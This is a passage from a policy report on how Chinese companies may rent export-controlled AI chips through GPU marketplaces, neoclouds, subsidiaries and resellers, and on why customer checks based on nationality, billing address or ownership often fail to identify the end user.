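Cryptocurrency could have kept the client's name out of bank records, but it would have been much less useful for hiding the client from Aw, who had to be sure somebody would pay for the servers. Even so, Aw might have known only the name of a subsidiary or another go-between.

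### Aethir's answer about China

In January 2025, CoinDesk published an interview with Mark Rydon, Aethir's co-founder. The article cited the Journal's report and said Chinese firms had rented computing power through companies similar to Aethir. "We don't accept high performance computing [requests] from places like China," Rydon said. He said H100s were "not meant to be in China" and added, "We geofence and don't allow that compute to onboard."

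Geofencing means allowing or blocking something based on its location. It is unclear what Aethir was blocking. The first sentence seems to refer to customers in China, but the word "requests" is CoinDesk's. The rest sounds more like a rule about hardware, because to "onboard" compute in this business normally means to add machines to the network, and Rydon's stated reason was that the chips should not be in China.

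Aethir's *Operational Requirements for Cloud Hosts* bars GPUs located in China or in countries under US or United Nations sanctions. This keeps Aethir from dealing in machines that may have been smuggled into China, but it does not prevent a company in Shanghai from using an Aethir server in Malaysia.

Rydon may have meant that Aethir turns away Chinese customers as well. But a block based on location might not stop a Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary, and Rydon did not say whether Aethir asks about parent companies.

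Rydon was clearer about why a token-based network needs checks. Many cryptocurrency projects aim to be "permissionless", meaning that anyone can take part without approval. Rydon said he did not think anyone knew how to build a truly permissionless hardware network, because a business could not risk machines joining and leaving without penalty. Large clients want somebody to answer for the service, and Rydon said this was necessary for $100 million deals. Someone at Aethir is therefore more likely to know the client when the deal is larger.

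The index of Aethir's documentation lists a page called "Connect Wallet and KYC" in the guide for hosts. The guide for customers has pages on wallets and orders, but none with KYC in the title. This suggests that the routine check in Aethir's online system is aimed at the people who supply the machines, as it is on Vast.ai. Aethir may still check its customers in other ways, since it can identify a business client while negotiating a contract.

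### What scattered machines can and cannot do

A peer-to-peer market may list thousands of GPUs, but a renter cannot simply combine them into one large cluster. When many machines train a model together, each works on a different part of the data. After every step they have to combine their results, which usually means exchanging one number for each of the model's parameters, the values that training adjusts.

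For a model with 70 billion parameters and 16-bit numbers, each machine has about 140 gigabytes to share. A typical H100 server in a cluster can send that much in about a third of a second over network links with a combined speed of 3,200 gigabits per second. A 1-gigabit internet connection would need almost 19 minutes. A training run takes many thousands of steps, and machines that exchanged results over such a connection at every step would spend nearly all their time waiting.

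Memory is another obstacle. Akash's programme for home owners accepts two Nvidia gaming cards, the RTX 4090 with 24 gigabytes of memory and the RTX 5090 with 32. The 70-billion-parameter model's weights alone take up 140 gigabytes, and ordinary training needs several times that.

By Nvidia's specifications, an RTX 4090 has a TPP of about 5,300, above the 4,800 export-control threshold for data-centre chips. But a renter would need more than 2,200 of them to reach the size threshold in the November 2026 rule.

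Loosely connected machines suit jobs that divide into independent pieces. The most important of these jobs is inference, or running a finished model, in which one machine can answer a user's question without exchanging data with the others. A model with 8 billion parameters takes about 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter and fits on a single gaming card. Fine-tuning, which adapts an existing model to a new purpose, can also fit on one machine if the developer changes only a small part of the model. Many of the small experiments that researchers run before committing to a larger one can fit on one machine too.

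Nanos and colleagues judged Vast.ai to be mainly for individual developers and hobbyists. They found that its containers prevented users from using the standard tools for running many servers as a single system, and that reliability varied unpredictably from one machine to the next. Vast.ai does offer clusters on request, but the reviewers had not been able to try them.

Servers rented through a marketplace can train an AI model as well as any neocloud's if they are in the same building and a fast network connects them. Aethir, for instance, accepts only whole servers with data-centre GPUs, and requires all the GPUs in a server to be the same model. How capable the rented hardware is depends more on whether the renter gets separate machines or a connected cluster than on whether it comes from a marketplace.

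### Training over slow links

Researchers have found ways to reduce the need for fast connections. In DiLoCo, a method Google DeepMind published in 2023, each group of machines trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before exchanging results with the others. In DeepMind's tests, this cut communication by a factor of 500 with little or no loss of quality.

Others have since applied similar methods to larger models. Prime Intellect, a US start-up, used one in 2024 to train INTELLECT-1 on servers across three continents, and followed it with INTELLECT-2 in 2025. Researchers at China Mobile, a state-owned telecoms company, and Zero Gravity Labs, a blockchain company, tested a method called DiLoCoX. In 2026, a team working on the blockchain network Bittensor trained a model called Covenant-72B over the internet.

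| Project | Date | Parameters | What the machines did |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | November 2024 | 10 billion | Up to 14 servers with eight H100s each trained the model from scratch |
| INTELLECT-2 | May 2025 | 32 billion | Scattered machines generated practice answers, which central servers used to improve an existing model |
| DiLoCoX | June 2025 | 107 billion | Researchers tested training over links of 1 gigabit per second |
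| Covenant-72B | March 2026 | 72 billion | Participants who could join and leave freely trained the model from scratch |

These results show that slow links no longer rule out training a fairly large model, but not that a developer could do it with a collection of gaming PCs. Each participant in INTELLECT-1 contributed a whole server of data-centre GPUs, and most of the communication ran over fast links inside each server. DiLoCoX was a test of a training method and, despite its size, did not necessarily produce a finished model that could rival a commercial one.

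Training also took a modest amount of computing. A common rule of thumb estimates the operations needed as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. Covenant-72B was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, which gives roughly 4.8 × 10²³ operations. Aw's 2,400 H100s, running at 40 per cent of their top speed, could have done this in about six days.

Prime Intellect went back to a conventional cluster for its next model, the 106-billion-parameter INTELLECT-3, which it trained on 512 H200 chips in 2025. A Chinese developer that can rent a cluster of this size has little technical reason to accept the extra complexity of training on scattered machines.

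INTELLECT-2 probably better shows where these markets could matter. Developers now improve models by having them attempt huge numbers of problems and learn from their successful answers. Generating the attempts is a form of inference, so it divides easily among separate machines, while a smaller central cluster updates the model. As this work takes up more of a developer's computing, the size of any one rental indicates the size of the project less reliably.

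### How large these markets are

The available figures come mostly from the companies themselves, and they measure different things. Vast.ai says it has "hundreds of hosts" and more than 120,000 developers, researchers and businesses as customers. Its search system has more than 10,000 listings, but one machine can appear in several of them, so this is not a count of machines or GPUs.

Aethir gives much larger numbers. Rydon's speaker profile for a conference, CoinDesk's *Mark Rydon*, credits the network with more than 435,000 GPUs in 93 countries, over 150 business clients and $147 million in annual recurring revenue. That revenue works out to about $340 per GPU per year, or 4 cents an hour. SUSTech, the university in Shenzhen, paid $1.20 an hour for an A100. At that price, the same revenue would cover only about 14,000 GPUs rented all year. Most of the GPUs in Aethir's total must therefore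 be idle, much cheaper than an A100 or rented for only a small part of the time.

Networks that reward owners for supplying hardware also give them a reason to exaggerate what they have. Akash's terms for people who supply hardware from home let it stop paying anyone who misrepresents a machine's specifications, for example by making one device look like another. The number of GPUs that owners register may therefore differ from the number that customers can use.

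Financial figures for the wider sector are even less informative. Reynolds cites a market value of $33 billion for the tokens of "decentralised physical infrastructure" networks, but that category includes projects that map streets and track flights. The market value also reflects what investors will pay for the tokens, which can be very different from what customers spend on computing.

Nobody has published a measurement of the Chinese share of these markets. On Akash, an outsider could use the public ledger to count leases and add up what renters paid, but would see wallet addresses instead of company names. Vast.ai could count the accounts that connect from Chinese IP addresses. That total would include students and hobbyists in China, but would leave out a Shanghai company whose engineers connected through its Singapore office.

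## Why checks on nationality and billing address miss the end user

Suppose a Shanghai company rents GPUs through its Singapore subsidiary, pays from a Singapore bank account and routes its engineers' connections through the Singapore office. It would pass most of the checks cloud providers commonly run without lying. The provider would have accurate information about the subsidiary but none about the Shanghai company using the chips.

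Providers run these checks on the customer of record, but US policy focuses on the end user and its ultimate parent. The November 2026 rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security covers "direct or indirect access" by Chinese-headquartered companies, so it still applies when they get access through a foreign customer of record.

### What each check can establish

Providers collected no uniform set of data before opening an account, but normally required an email address and a payment method, according to what companies told the Bureau of Industry and Security, as summarised in its *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). That proposal, aimed mainly at hackers who rent US servers, would set a minimum that also included the customer's name, address, telephone number and IP addresses. The table covers the checks most relevant to nationality and location.

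| Check | What it can establish | About whom | Why the answer may not help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing address | Where the invoice goes | Whoever pays the provider | A reseller or distributor pays, then bills its client separately |
| Card country | Where the bank that issued the card is | The cardholder | A reseller or foreign subsidiary uses its own card |
| Login address | Which internet connection reached the provider | The operator of that connection | Engineers connect through a foreign office or an intermediary's server |
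| Identity document | That a person exists and holds the document | The person who opens the account | That person is an employee, a nominee director or a stranger paid to help |
| Company registration | That a company exists, and in which country | The customer of record | The customer is a subsidiary or shell company of a Chinese group |
| Sanctions-list match | Whether a name is on a government list | The company or person named | The customer is an unlisted subsidiary, or its Chinese parent is on no list |
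| Signed declaration | What someone stated, and when | The signatory | A reseller answers for its direct clients and does not know who their clients are |

The billing address is least useful when a reseller is involved, because it is often the reseller's, even when the account is in the client's own name, as at AWS. The card's country has a similar weakness, since the issuing bank will have checked the cardholder but has no reason to ask who uses the servers. Cards also matter mostly for small accounts. A tenant that takes a whole cluster will normally pay by bank transfer, which shows the provider the name of the sending company, and that company may be a subsidiary like Apex.

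A login address is more informative when it is in China than when it isn't. If most logins come from Beijing, somebody in Beijing is probably using the account, though they may work for the local office of a German carmaker, which is not a Chinese customer. The provider learns very little if no logins come from China, because many companies send all their staff's traffic through one office for security reasons, and an intermediary can do the same for its clients.

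Qian's *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* notes that in the grey market for AI models, the provider sees only the proxy server's address. Qian says she can use Claude from mainland China through a connection in Singapore without triggering an identity check. She also notes that Singapore had the world's highest use of Claude per person in April 2026. Users elsewhere who connect through Singapore may account for part of that, but Singapore is also a rich city with many technology companies' regional offices.

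Identity documents are harder to invent than addresses. In April 2026, Anthropic began asking some users for a government photo ID and a live selfie. Qian reports that intermediaries can respond with forgeries, or use agents who recruit real people in poorer countries to complete the check. A recruit's document is genuine and the face matches it, but the recruit is not the end user. It is hard to say how common this is. Business customers seldom need forgeries or recruits, because a Singapore subsidiary's actual director can show a genuine passport.

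### Company registration and the wrong kind of owner

Checking where a company is registered can miss the end user even when the provider also asks about the company's owners. The Bureau of Industry and Security's 2024 proposal would treat any company organised under US law, and anyone located in the United States, as a US person. Providers would have to verify the identity only of foreign customers and foreign beneficial owners. The proposal defined a beneficial owner as an individual who holds at least 25 per cent of the customer or exercises "substantial control" over it.

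A Californian subsidiary of a listed Shenzhen group with thousands of small shareholders may have no individual owner who holds 25 per cent. In that case, if the provider decides that the local manager, who lives in San Jose, is the person in substantial control, the customer and its only beneficial owner are both US persons, and the provider does not have to verify either of them. A stricter provider might name the group's chairman in Shenzhen instead. The agency asked for comments on what "substantial control" should mean.

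The definition makes sense for catching hackers, because investigators need a person to pursue. But to apply the chip rule, a provider must know where a company is headquartered, and an individual owner's name does not establish that. The ultimate parent and the beneficial owner can be in different countries, and a provider that has carefully identified one may know nothing about the other.

### How list screening failed at Microsoft

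The best-documented case of list screening missing customers behind resellers involved software licences rather than GPUs. In April 2023, Microsoft agreed to pay about $3 million to the US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) over dealings with sanctioned customers, most of them Russian companies or people in Crimea. OFAC (2023) counted 1,339 apparent violations between 2012 and 2019, involving sales and services worth $12.1 million.

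Many of the sales went through distributors and resellers. In some programmes they did not give Microsoft complete or accurate information about the end customers, and Microsoft did not obtain it elsewhere. Even when Microsoft had a customer's name, its screening missed companies that were at least half-owned by sanctioned parties but not on sanctions lists themselves. It also missed names in Cyrillic or Chinese characters, although many customers in Russia and China had supplied their details in those scripts. Microsoft's databases contained addresses and tax numbers that might have identified some customers, but the screening system did not combine them.

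Some of these faults can be fixed. Microsoft now has investigators who together work in 16 languages, and it screens customers continuously instead of once per sale. But better matching against sanctions lists would not solve the problem for chips, because the chip rule covers every company headquartered in China, and the great majority of them are on no list.

The Entity List also still has the gap that SenseTime used, because it covers a listed company's branches but not its legally separate subsidiaries, as Arnold & Porter's *DOC Suspends Enforcement of the Affiliates Rule for One Year* (2025) explains. Kharon, which sells data on such risks, warns that dealing with an unlisted subsidiary is not necessarily safe. Finding no match on the list is therefore weak evidence about who owns a company and no evidence about who its clients are.

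### What a declaration covers

The value of a signed declaration depends on its wording. A Singapore reseller that rents only to another Singapore reseller can truthfully declare that none of its customers is headquartered in China. To declare truthfully that no Chinese-headquartered company has access to the servers, directly or through others, it would need to know who the second reseller's clients are. The provider cannot tell from the declaration alone whether the reseller checked, signed without checking, or lied.

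### How the end user's name gets lost

An end user's name may have to pass through several companies before it reaches the provider, and each one can make it less likely to arrive. If there are three intermediaries and each has an 80% chance of passing on the true end user's name, the provider has about a 51% chance of learning it (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). The 80% figure is invented for illustration, because nobody has measured how often resellers pass on a client's name.

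| Number of intermediaries | If each passes on the name 80% of the time | If each does so 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 95% |
| 2 | 64% | 90% |
| 3 | 51% | 86% |
| 5 | 33% | 77% |

If a customer's name had to pass through three intermediaries, each would have to pass it on about 97 per cent of the time for the provider to learn it 90 per cent of the time. Some intermediaries may not have the name at all. The Bureau of Industry and Security observed in its 2024 proposal that foreign resellers "might not track identity".

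The calculation assumes that the intermediaries act independently. This assumption overstates the provider's chances of identifying an end user that wants to stay hidden, because the end user can look for a reseller that never names its clients, and one such reseller in the chain reduces those chances to zero. It may understate them if the provider's contract requires every reseller in the chain to identify the end user and the provider enforces that requirement.

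When the end user's name gets lost, the last intermediary may fill in the provider's form with the best name it has, which could be another reseller or a subsidiary. So in many of the remaining 49 per cent of cases, the provider might have a complete and accurate file about the wrong company. That is arguably worse than an empty field, which at least shows that something is missing.

Names also go out of date. A company can rent a cluster for its own use and begin reselling half of it six months later. If 1 per cent of accounts acquired a new end user each month without the provider's knowledge, about 70 per cent of initially correct names would still be correct after three years. With the three intermediaries above as well, the provider would have the right name in about 36 per cent of cases. According to Morrison Foerster, the November 2026 rule also applies when the use of the chips changes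 after export, so a check at signing would not be enough.

### False alarms

A provider can also look for signs that a customer is not what it seems. This is difficult because most customers have nothing to hide. In another invented example, a provider has 1,000 business customers, of which 20 have a hidden Chinese end user. It runs a check that flags 5 per cent of those 20 and 3 per cent of the other 980.

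| | Hidden Chinese end user | No Chinese end user | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1 | 29 | 30 |
| Not flagged | 19 | 951 | 970 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The provider investigates 30 flagged customers to find one with a hidden Chinese end user. A flag raises the chance that a customer has such an end user from 2 per cent to only about 3.3 per cent, while passing the check lowers it to 1.96 per cent. The provider therefore learns almost nothing when a customer passes.

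A hit rate of 5 per cent is plausible because these customers hide behind a foreign address, a foreign card and a foreign director. The check catches one only if it makes a mistake, such as when an engineer logs in from home in Shenzhen. The check also flags innocent customers, such as a Malaysian company that pays with a Hong Kong card or a French company whose staff log in while visiting Shanghai.

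The same check can look much better in a provider's own statistics. Suppose another 30 customers openly give an address in Shanghai, and the check flags all of them. Now 31 of the provider's roughly 60 flags are correct, or about half, but the check still misses 19 of the 20 hidden users. The provider won't know about these misses unless it finds some of those users in another way.

Adding more checks of this quality doesn't help much. If the provider ran seven of them, all independent, and investigated every customer that failed at least one, it would catch about six of the 20 hidden users and flag about 188 innocent customers. In practice the checks are far from independent. A Singapore subsidiary's address, bank card, registration and director all belong to the same real company, so a customer that passes one check will usually pass the others.

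False alarms matter most to a platform with thousands of small accounts. A neocloud with one large tenant can investigate that tenant. Even if a thorough review cost $20,000, thirty reviews would cost $600,000, or 0.6 per cent of what Indosat paid for the racks that INF Tech uses. A provider that does not know who uses its large cluster therefore cannot easily blame false alarms. More likely, it accepted an intermediary's word or did not want to ask.

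### A person's nationality and a company's control

Nationality checks produce both false positives and false negatives. They would flag a Toronto start-up run by a Chinese citizen, although the company is not a Chinese customer, and miss a Shenzhen group that made a Canadian the director of its Singapore subsidiary. Megaspeed's former chief executive was a Singaporean citizen who lived in Shanghai, so a passport check would have shown Singapore but not where the executive ran the company from.

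Anthropic once let Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries use Claude. Its *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) extended the ban on use in China to companies under Chinese control wherever they operate, including any majority-owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in China. Anthropic argued that the law can compel such companies to share data or help intelligence services, even if their staff would rather not. On this view, the risk remains whatever passports a subsidiary's staff hold.

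The Chinese state can also put pressure on individuals. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires citizens as well as organisations to support intelligence work, and an engineer in Toronto may have family in China. That could be a reason for the start-up to control who can copy its model weights. But this risk does not make the start-up's computing work Chinese, and a cloud provider that refused the start-up would be cutting it off over a risk the start-up is better placed to manage.

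Some of the confusion probably comes from another part of US export law, where nationality does matter. Giving controlled technology, such as chip designs, to a foreign citizen inside the United States can count as an export to that person's country. Companies that handle such technology therefore have good reason to ask about citizenship, but the headquarters test for renting chips does not depend on it.

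Screening by nationality also carries legal risks. Britain's Equality Act treats nationality as part of race and generally bars businesses from discriminating on that basis in providing services. US law gives people the same right to make contracts regardless of race, which the Supreme Court has interpreted to include ancestry. A provider that turned away customers because their directors had Chinese names could face a claim under laws like these. It would also be unfair, since a founder in Toronto with a Chinese passport may be able to produce every ownership record the company has.

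More data on individuals would not fix this. WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026) describes a proposal by FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crime bureau, to change how often banks collect information about the beneficial owners of business accounts, and what they collect about immigration status. Even if cloud providers could use such records, a beneficial owner's immigration status would not show where the ultimate parent is headquartered.

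### Why providers may prefer not to ask

Revenue is the most obvious reason for providers not to ask who their customers are. The research firm SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies had delayed or cancelled in roughly the first two weeks after the November 2026 rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). Some of that business may not have been hidden, and some may return once companies have licences. But the figure gives an idea of how much a provider could lose by asking who its customers were and acting on the answer. A neocloud that depends on one tenant could lose the whole project if it had to turn that tenant away.

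The Microsoft case shows how this pressure affects individual employees. Microsoft's screening caught a subsidiary of Stroygazmontazh, a sanctioned Russian company in the oil and gas industry, and Microsoft rejected it as a customer. According to OFAC, employees of Microsoft Russia then arranged the subsidiary's orders under a pseudonym. Employees who stood to gain from the sale could get around the screening even after it had identified the customer correctly.

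Microsoft's penalty was a modest $3.3 million in total, a little over a quarter of the value of the sales. That included about $350,000 owed to the Bureau of Industry and Security after a credit for the OFAC settlement. The total understates the deterrent, because Microsoft had reported the violations itself, OFAC found no evidence that its managers in the United States knew of them, and the maximum penalty was $404 million. The internal investigation, which needed more than 20 Russian-speaking lawyers, must also have been expensive. Still, a provider might risk a fine for a contract worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

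Until November 2026, most providers of remote computing did not face that risk, and if they didn't ask whether a tenant was Chinese, they didn't have to tell a server maker that it was.

Confidentiality is a more respectable reason for providers to limit their checks. When the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed its identity rules in 2024, the hosting industry's i2Coalition (2024) said it had "grave concerns" about the effects on companies and on users who value the privacy of their personal and commercial information. The technology think tank ITIF argued in *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) that collecting and sharing customer details would create new privacy risks. Resellers also worry that if they tell a provider who their best clients are, the provider could sell to those clients directly.

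Neoclouds also compete with providers that ask for less information. Suppose two neoclouds in Malaysia are bidding for the same tenant. One requires an ownership chart up to the ultimate parent and the names of everyone who will use the cluster, while the other requires only a registration certificate and a deposit. A tenant with nothing to hide may well choose the second because it can start a month earlier. The stricter neocloud loses honest customers as well as Chinese ones that hide their identity, while any benefit to US security is shared by everyone.

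Companies made a similar argument to the Bureau of Industry and Security, warning that foreign customers would move to providers headquartered outside the United States. SIIA, a software trade group, added that the costs would fall most heavily on small and medium-sized businesses and that identity checks might lead to evasion rather than deter anyone. These groups had an interest in avoiding new duties, but Feldgoise and Dohmen, two CSET researchers who supported identity checks, shared part of the concern. In *Comment on BIS Request for Comment*, they warned that a separate duty to report AI training could send developers to foreign providers if it applied only to US ones. The November 2026 rule partly addresses this objection because it applies to the covered chips wherever they are, whatever the provider's nationality.

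### What simple checks are still good for

Simple checks still have some value. Feldgoise and Dohmen called customer identification an important step despite its limitations, and two good arguments support that view.

Simple checks still catch some users, because many are careless or in a hurry. Several of the Chinese institutions in the tenders Reuters reported on sought access to US clouds under their own names, and would fail even a basic check. Anthropic's detection of 24,000 fraudulent accounts also suggests that people who try to hide make mistakes, although nobody knows how many accounts it missed. Those who evade a check have to find an intermediary, pay it and trust it with their data. That may deter a student who wants one GPU for a weekend, but the cost of a subsidiary in Singapore hardly matters to a company renting a $100 million cluster, so simple checks work worst on the customers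 US policymakers are most concerned about.

Once a provider asks in writing who will use the servers, an intermediary must name its client, refuse to answer or lie. A lie gives investigators a signed, dated statement that they can compare with emails and payment records if they ever obtain them. Honest employees may also refuse to sign a statement they know is false.

A signed declaration is useful only if the customer has to state who the end user is. A false billing address does little to help a prosecutor if the dispute is about whose model was being trained. A distributor with a business to protect will think harder before signing than the nominee director of a shell company, but a court in the provider's country may not be able to reach either. Providers may value a declaration mainly as protection for themselves, and so have little reason to check whether it is true. The nearest public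 example of authorities following up such statements is Singapore's investigation into possible false declarations, which concerns the purchase of servers, not their rental.

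## What would reveal the end user: ownership records, duties on resellers and signs in usage

Better checks could trace a customer's owners, make resellers name their clients, or look at how the customer uses the machines. Each could help identify Chinese customers like those described so far, but works on only some arrangements.

### How banks trace owners

US banks already have to ask who owns their business customers, under a rule issued in 2016 by FinCEN, the Treasury's financial-crime bureau. A company opening an account must name every individual who owns at least 25 per cent of it, plus one person with a leading role in running it, such as the chief executive. The bank then verifies those people's identities, for instance from their passports. It can generally take the company's word that they are the owners, unless it knows of a reason to doubt this. A bank can therefore follow the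 rule and still not know who really owns the company.

Indirect stakes count too. If someone owns 60 per cent of a holding company that owns half of the customer, that person's stake is 30 per cent (0.6 × 0.5), and the customer has to name them. If the holding company owns only 40 per cent of the customer, the person's stake falls to 24 per cent and the customer doesn't have to name them.

Other US rules use different thresholds, and they don't all look for the same kind of owner.

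| Check | Threshold | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Bank's beneficial-owner check | 25 per cent, plus one person who runs the company | Individuals |
| Treasury sanctions | 50 per cent, adding together the stakes of all sanctioned owners | Sanctioned people and companies |
| Headquarters test for advanced chips | No percentage; what counts is where the ultimate parent has its headquarters | Companies |

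A cloud provider could adapt the banks' method to the headquarters test by following the chain of companies upwards instead of looking for individuals. In Apex's case, this would have led to Alibaba if Apex had handed over the non-public Cayman shareholder records.

Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, propose something similar for companies that export chips. In high-risk cases, the exporter would collect the buyer's full ownership structure, the names of its directors and main shareholders, the intended use and the address of the data centre. Software would then search company filings for links to restricted parties. They rate the method as moderately effective, based on their own judgement rather than tests. Its main weakness is that software with old or incomplete records can miss a well-hidden owner. They also regard it as a pre-sale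 check, which cannot show what happens to the chips afterwards.

Ownership tracing works best on subsidiaries. If a Singaporean investor really owns a reseller, a perfect ownership chart will lead only to that investor, even if all the reseller's clients are in Shanghai.

Old ownership links are also hard to interpret. *The ‘Red Flags’ Behind Nvidia Customer Megaspeed* (Ganguly, 2026) used corporate records to connect Megaspeed to past Chinese state investment. That history is a good reason to ask who controls the company now, but it does not identify its customers.

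### US ownership records after 2025

From January 2024, most small companies in the United States had to report their beneficial owners to FinCEN, which was building a central register. In March 2025, FinCEN exempted all companies formed in the United States and kept the duty only for foreign companies registered to do business there. RiCloud AI, the San Jose company with a parent in Shenzhen, was incorporated later that year, so it did not have to report its owners.

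Even without this change, cloud providers could not have searched the register, because the law opened it mainly to government agencies and to banks that had the customer's consent.

FinCEN has since relaxed the banks' own checks. It first let banks stop collecting owners' details each time an existing customer opened another account, and in November 2026 it proposed making this permanent. WilmerHale welcomes the change because asking the same customer the same questions has little value, which is probably right for most businesses. But a company can change hands between opening one account and the next, and a cloud provider that relied on the bank's earlier check would not learn about the new owner.

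### Making resellers identify their clients

A reseller knows its own clients, so the most direct remedy is to make it find out who they are and keep a record. The identity checks that BIS proposed in January 2024 would have applied to US cloud providers' foreign resellers as well as to the providers themselves, as Miller & Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash* notes. Crowell & Moring's *Who IaaS Your Foreign Customer* explains that each provider would have had to make sure that its foreign resellers had a customer identification programme. ("IaaS" stands for infrastructure as a service, the renting of computing power and storage.)

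The proposal would also have required providers to report when foreign customers used their machines to train large AI models that could help with cyber-attacks, and resellers to supply the same information, according to a summary on Mondaq, a website that carries law firms' articles. Arnold & Porter's *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification* (2024) notes that, under the proposal, the Secretary of Commerce could have banned or restricted customers from particular countries.

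The proposal would have helped with resold accounts at the large US clouds. A Singapore company that resells AWS would have had to verify its clients instead of just reporting their names and addresses. But Megaspeed, Indosat and Aolani are not US providers, and they rent out their own machines, so the proposal would not have covered their tenants.

The industry objected to the cost, the loss of privacy and the risk of losing customers to foreign competitors, and this gap supports the last objection. A Shanghai company that could no longer get a server through an AWS reseller could have tried a Malaysian neocloud.

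The proposal seems never to have become a final rule. Comments closed in April 2024, and companies would have had a year after a final rule to set up their programmes. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the executive order on which the AI-training reports were based. The identity checks were based on a separate order, which Trump signed in January 2021, so the Commerce Department could presumably still revive them.

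### Warning signs for chip sellers

BIS's guidance of May 2025 addresses the problem through the companies that sell chips and servers. Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* notes that it includes warning signs specific to data centres and cloud providers. Under the guidance, sellers should check where a provider's users have their headquarters, whether a new customer was incorporated after the first chip controls of October 2022, and whether its data centre has enough power, cooling and space for the servers.

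A company's date of incorporation is easy to check, but it doesn't reliably separate suspicious companies from honest ones. Apex, Swiftdata and RiCloud AI all date from after October 2022, but so do many honest neoclouds, because demand for AI computing took off at about the same time. A check for companies formed after that date would also have missed Megaspeed, which began in 2015 under another name.

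The question about power is better suited to catching smugglers, because if a company orders more servers than the building can run, some are probably going elsewhere.

The guidance is advisory, but a seller cannot safely ignore it. Avellar and Grunewald explain that a warning sign creates a duty to ask questions, and that a company may not avoid that duty by telling sales staff to discourage customers from discussing how they will use the chips.

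### The list of remote users in the H200 rule

BIS's January 2026 rule on H200 exports to China requires anyone seeking case-by-case review to submit the names of any intended remote users who are in China, Macau, Russia, Iran or four other countries, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of them. The exporter must get these names from the company that will receive the chips, or from anyone else in the deal who knows them.

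The receiving company must also describe the checks it uses to keep out military users, weapons programmes and companies on the Entity List. If the receiving company rents out the chips, the exporter must verify that the company won't pass on the weights of models trained on them to anyone not named in the application, unless BIS agrees. This is a sensible addition because an organisation that receives a finished model gets most of the benefit of the chips without using them directly.

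For layered customers, the rule has a big advantage over a billing-address check because it covers the user and the user's ultimate parent. But the names pass through the same chain of companies, and any of them can omit a name. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) argues that the safeguards will be hard to enforce inside China, where a company can redirect chips after import and use shell companies to hide who benefits.

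BIS does not seem to have expected the new policy to add much work. It estimated 100 more licence applications a year and 28.3 more hours of paperwork, or about 17 minutes per application. Seventeen minutes might be enough to fill in the form, but not to establish who owns even one remote user.

The rule also did not apply to most of the cases in South-East Asia, because it covers H200s going to China and Macau. A Malaysian neocloud that bought H200s in early 2026 normally needed no licence, so it had no list to submit.

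### Know-your-customer checks for large amounts of computing

Egan and Heim (2023) proposed that cloud providers check only the customers who use the most computing power. Their paper, *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, modelled the scheme on banking. A provider would verify the customer's directors and beneficial owners, ask what the computing was for and, where relevant, investigate anyone to whom the customer was subletting it. It would also monitor customers for changes and report high-risk ones to the government. Egan and Heim opposed a blanket ban on Chinese cloud customers, partly because a provider can cut off access at any time, but nobody can take back a chip that has gone to China.

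The proposed threshold is roughly the amount of computing used to train a model like GPT-4, which outside estimates put at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. Providers could measure this without looking at the customer's data, because they already bill by the chip-hour. They would get warnings at, say, 50 and 80 per cent of the threshold.

At 40 per cent of top speed, for example, the 32 racks in INF Tech's Jakarta cluster would set off the first warning after about 50 days, the second after 80 and the full check after 100. ByteDance's planned 500 racks would reach the threshold in less than a week. For orders that large, the provider would not need to wait for a warning, because the contract shows how much computing the customer is buying.

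A threshold on total computation can catch different customers from a threshold on cluster size. A tenant with exactly 12,000,000 TPP, the size threshold in the November 2026 rule, would take about two years to perform 2 × 10²⁵ operations at the same 40 per cent utilisation.

A customer can stay under either threshold by splitting its work among several providers. Banks have the same problem with customers who break up large cash deposits to avoid the $10,000 reporting limit. Egan and Heim suggest that cloud providers compare customers, possibly with a cryptographic technique called private set intersection, which lets two companies find the names on both their customer lists without revealing the rest. They warn that US antitrust law may restrict such exchanges between competitors.

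Comparing customer names would not be enough to identify a company that rents through different intermediaries. If a Shenzhen group rents from one provider through a Singapore subsidiary and from another through a Malaysian reseller, the two providers' customer lists have no name in common. The providers would first have to trace both customers to the Shenzhen group and then compare the ultimate parents.

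Avellar and Grunewald have a newer proposal that relies less on trusting the provider. Twice a year, each cloud provider would add up the computing it had supplied to every large customer and report the totals to BIS or an independent auditor, with supporting billing and usage records. Each total would be the number of chips multiplied by their top speed, the share of that speed in use and the time in seconds. An auditor could see from this that a provider had 2,000 GPUs running at full capacity but paying customers for only 500. The audit would still attribute the work to the customer of record, so it would need to be combined with an ownership check.

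They also suggest comparing a customer's stated use with its line of business. This would flag the Taiwanese whisky importer that planned to lease 300 AI servers, but probably not INF Tech, an AI developer with an obvious use for a cluster. They rate the method's effectiveness as low because a determined buyer can set up or acquire a company with a suitable business.

### What usage can reveal

Without reading a customer's files, a provider can see how many GPUs the customer has rented, for how long and how they are connected. It can also see how much data goes in and out and which internet addresses people log in from. The table lists some signs of a hidden end user and innocent explanations for them. Egan and Heim list the third sign as a risk factor; the others are inferences from how cloud rental works.

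| Sign | What it suggests | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| More people log in than the customer employs | Another organisation is using the machines | The customer uses contractors |
| One account runs many unrelated jobs | The customer is reselling | A large company has many teams |
| Large amounts of data go to or from China | Someone in China supplies the data or receives the results | The customer serves users in China |
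| The order is far too large for the customer's business | A parent or client is behind it | Investors have just funded a start-up |
| Logins fall sharply in the first week of October | The staff are in mainland China, where this is a holiday | The project has reached a quiet stage |

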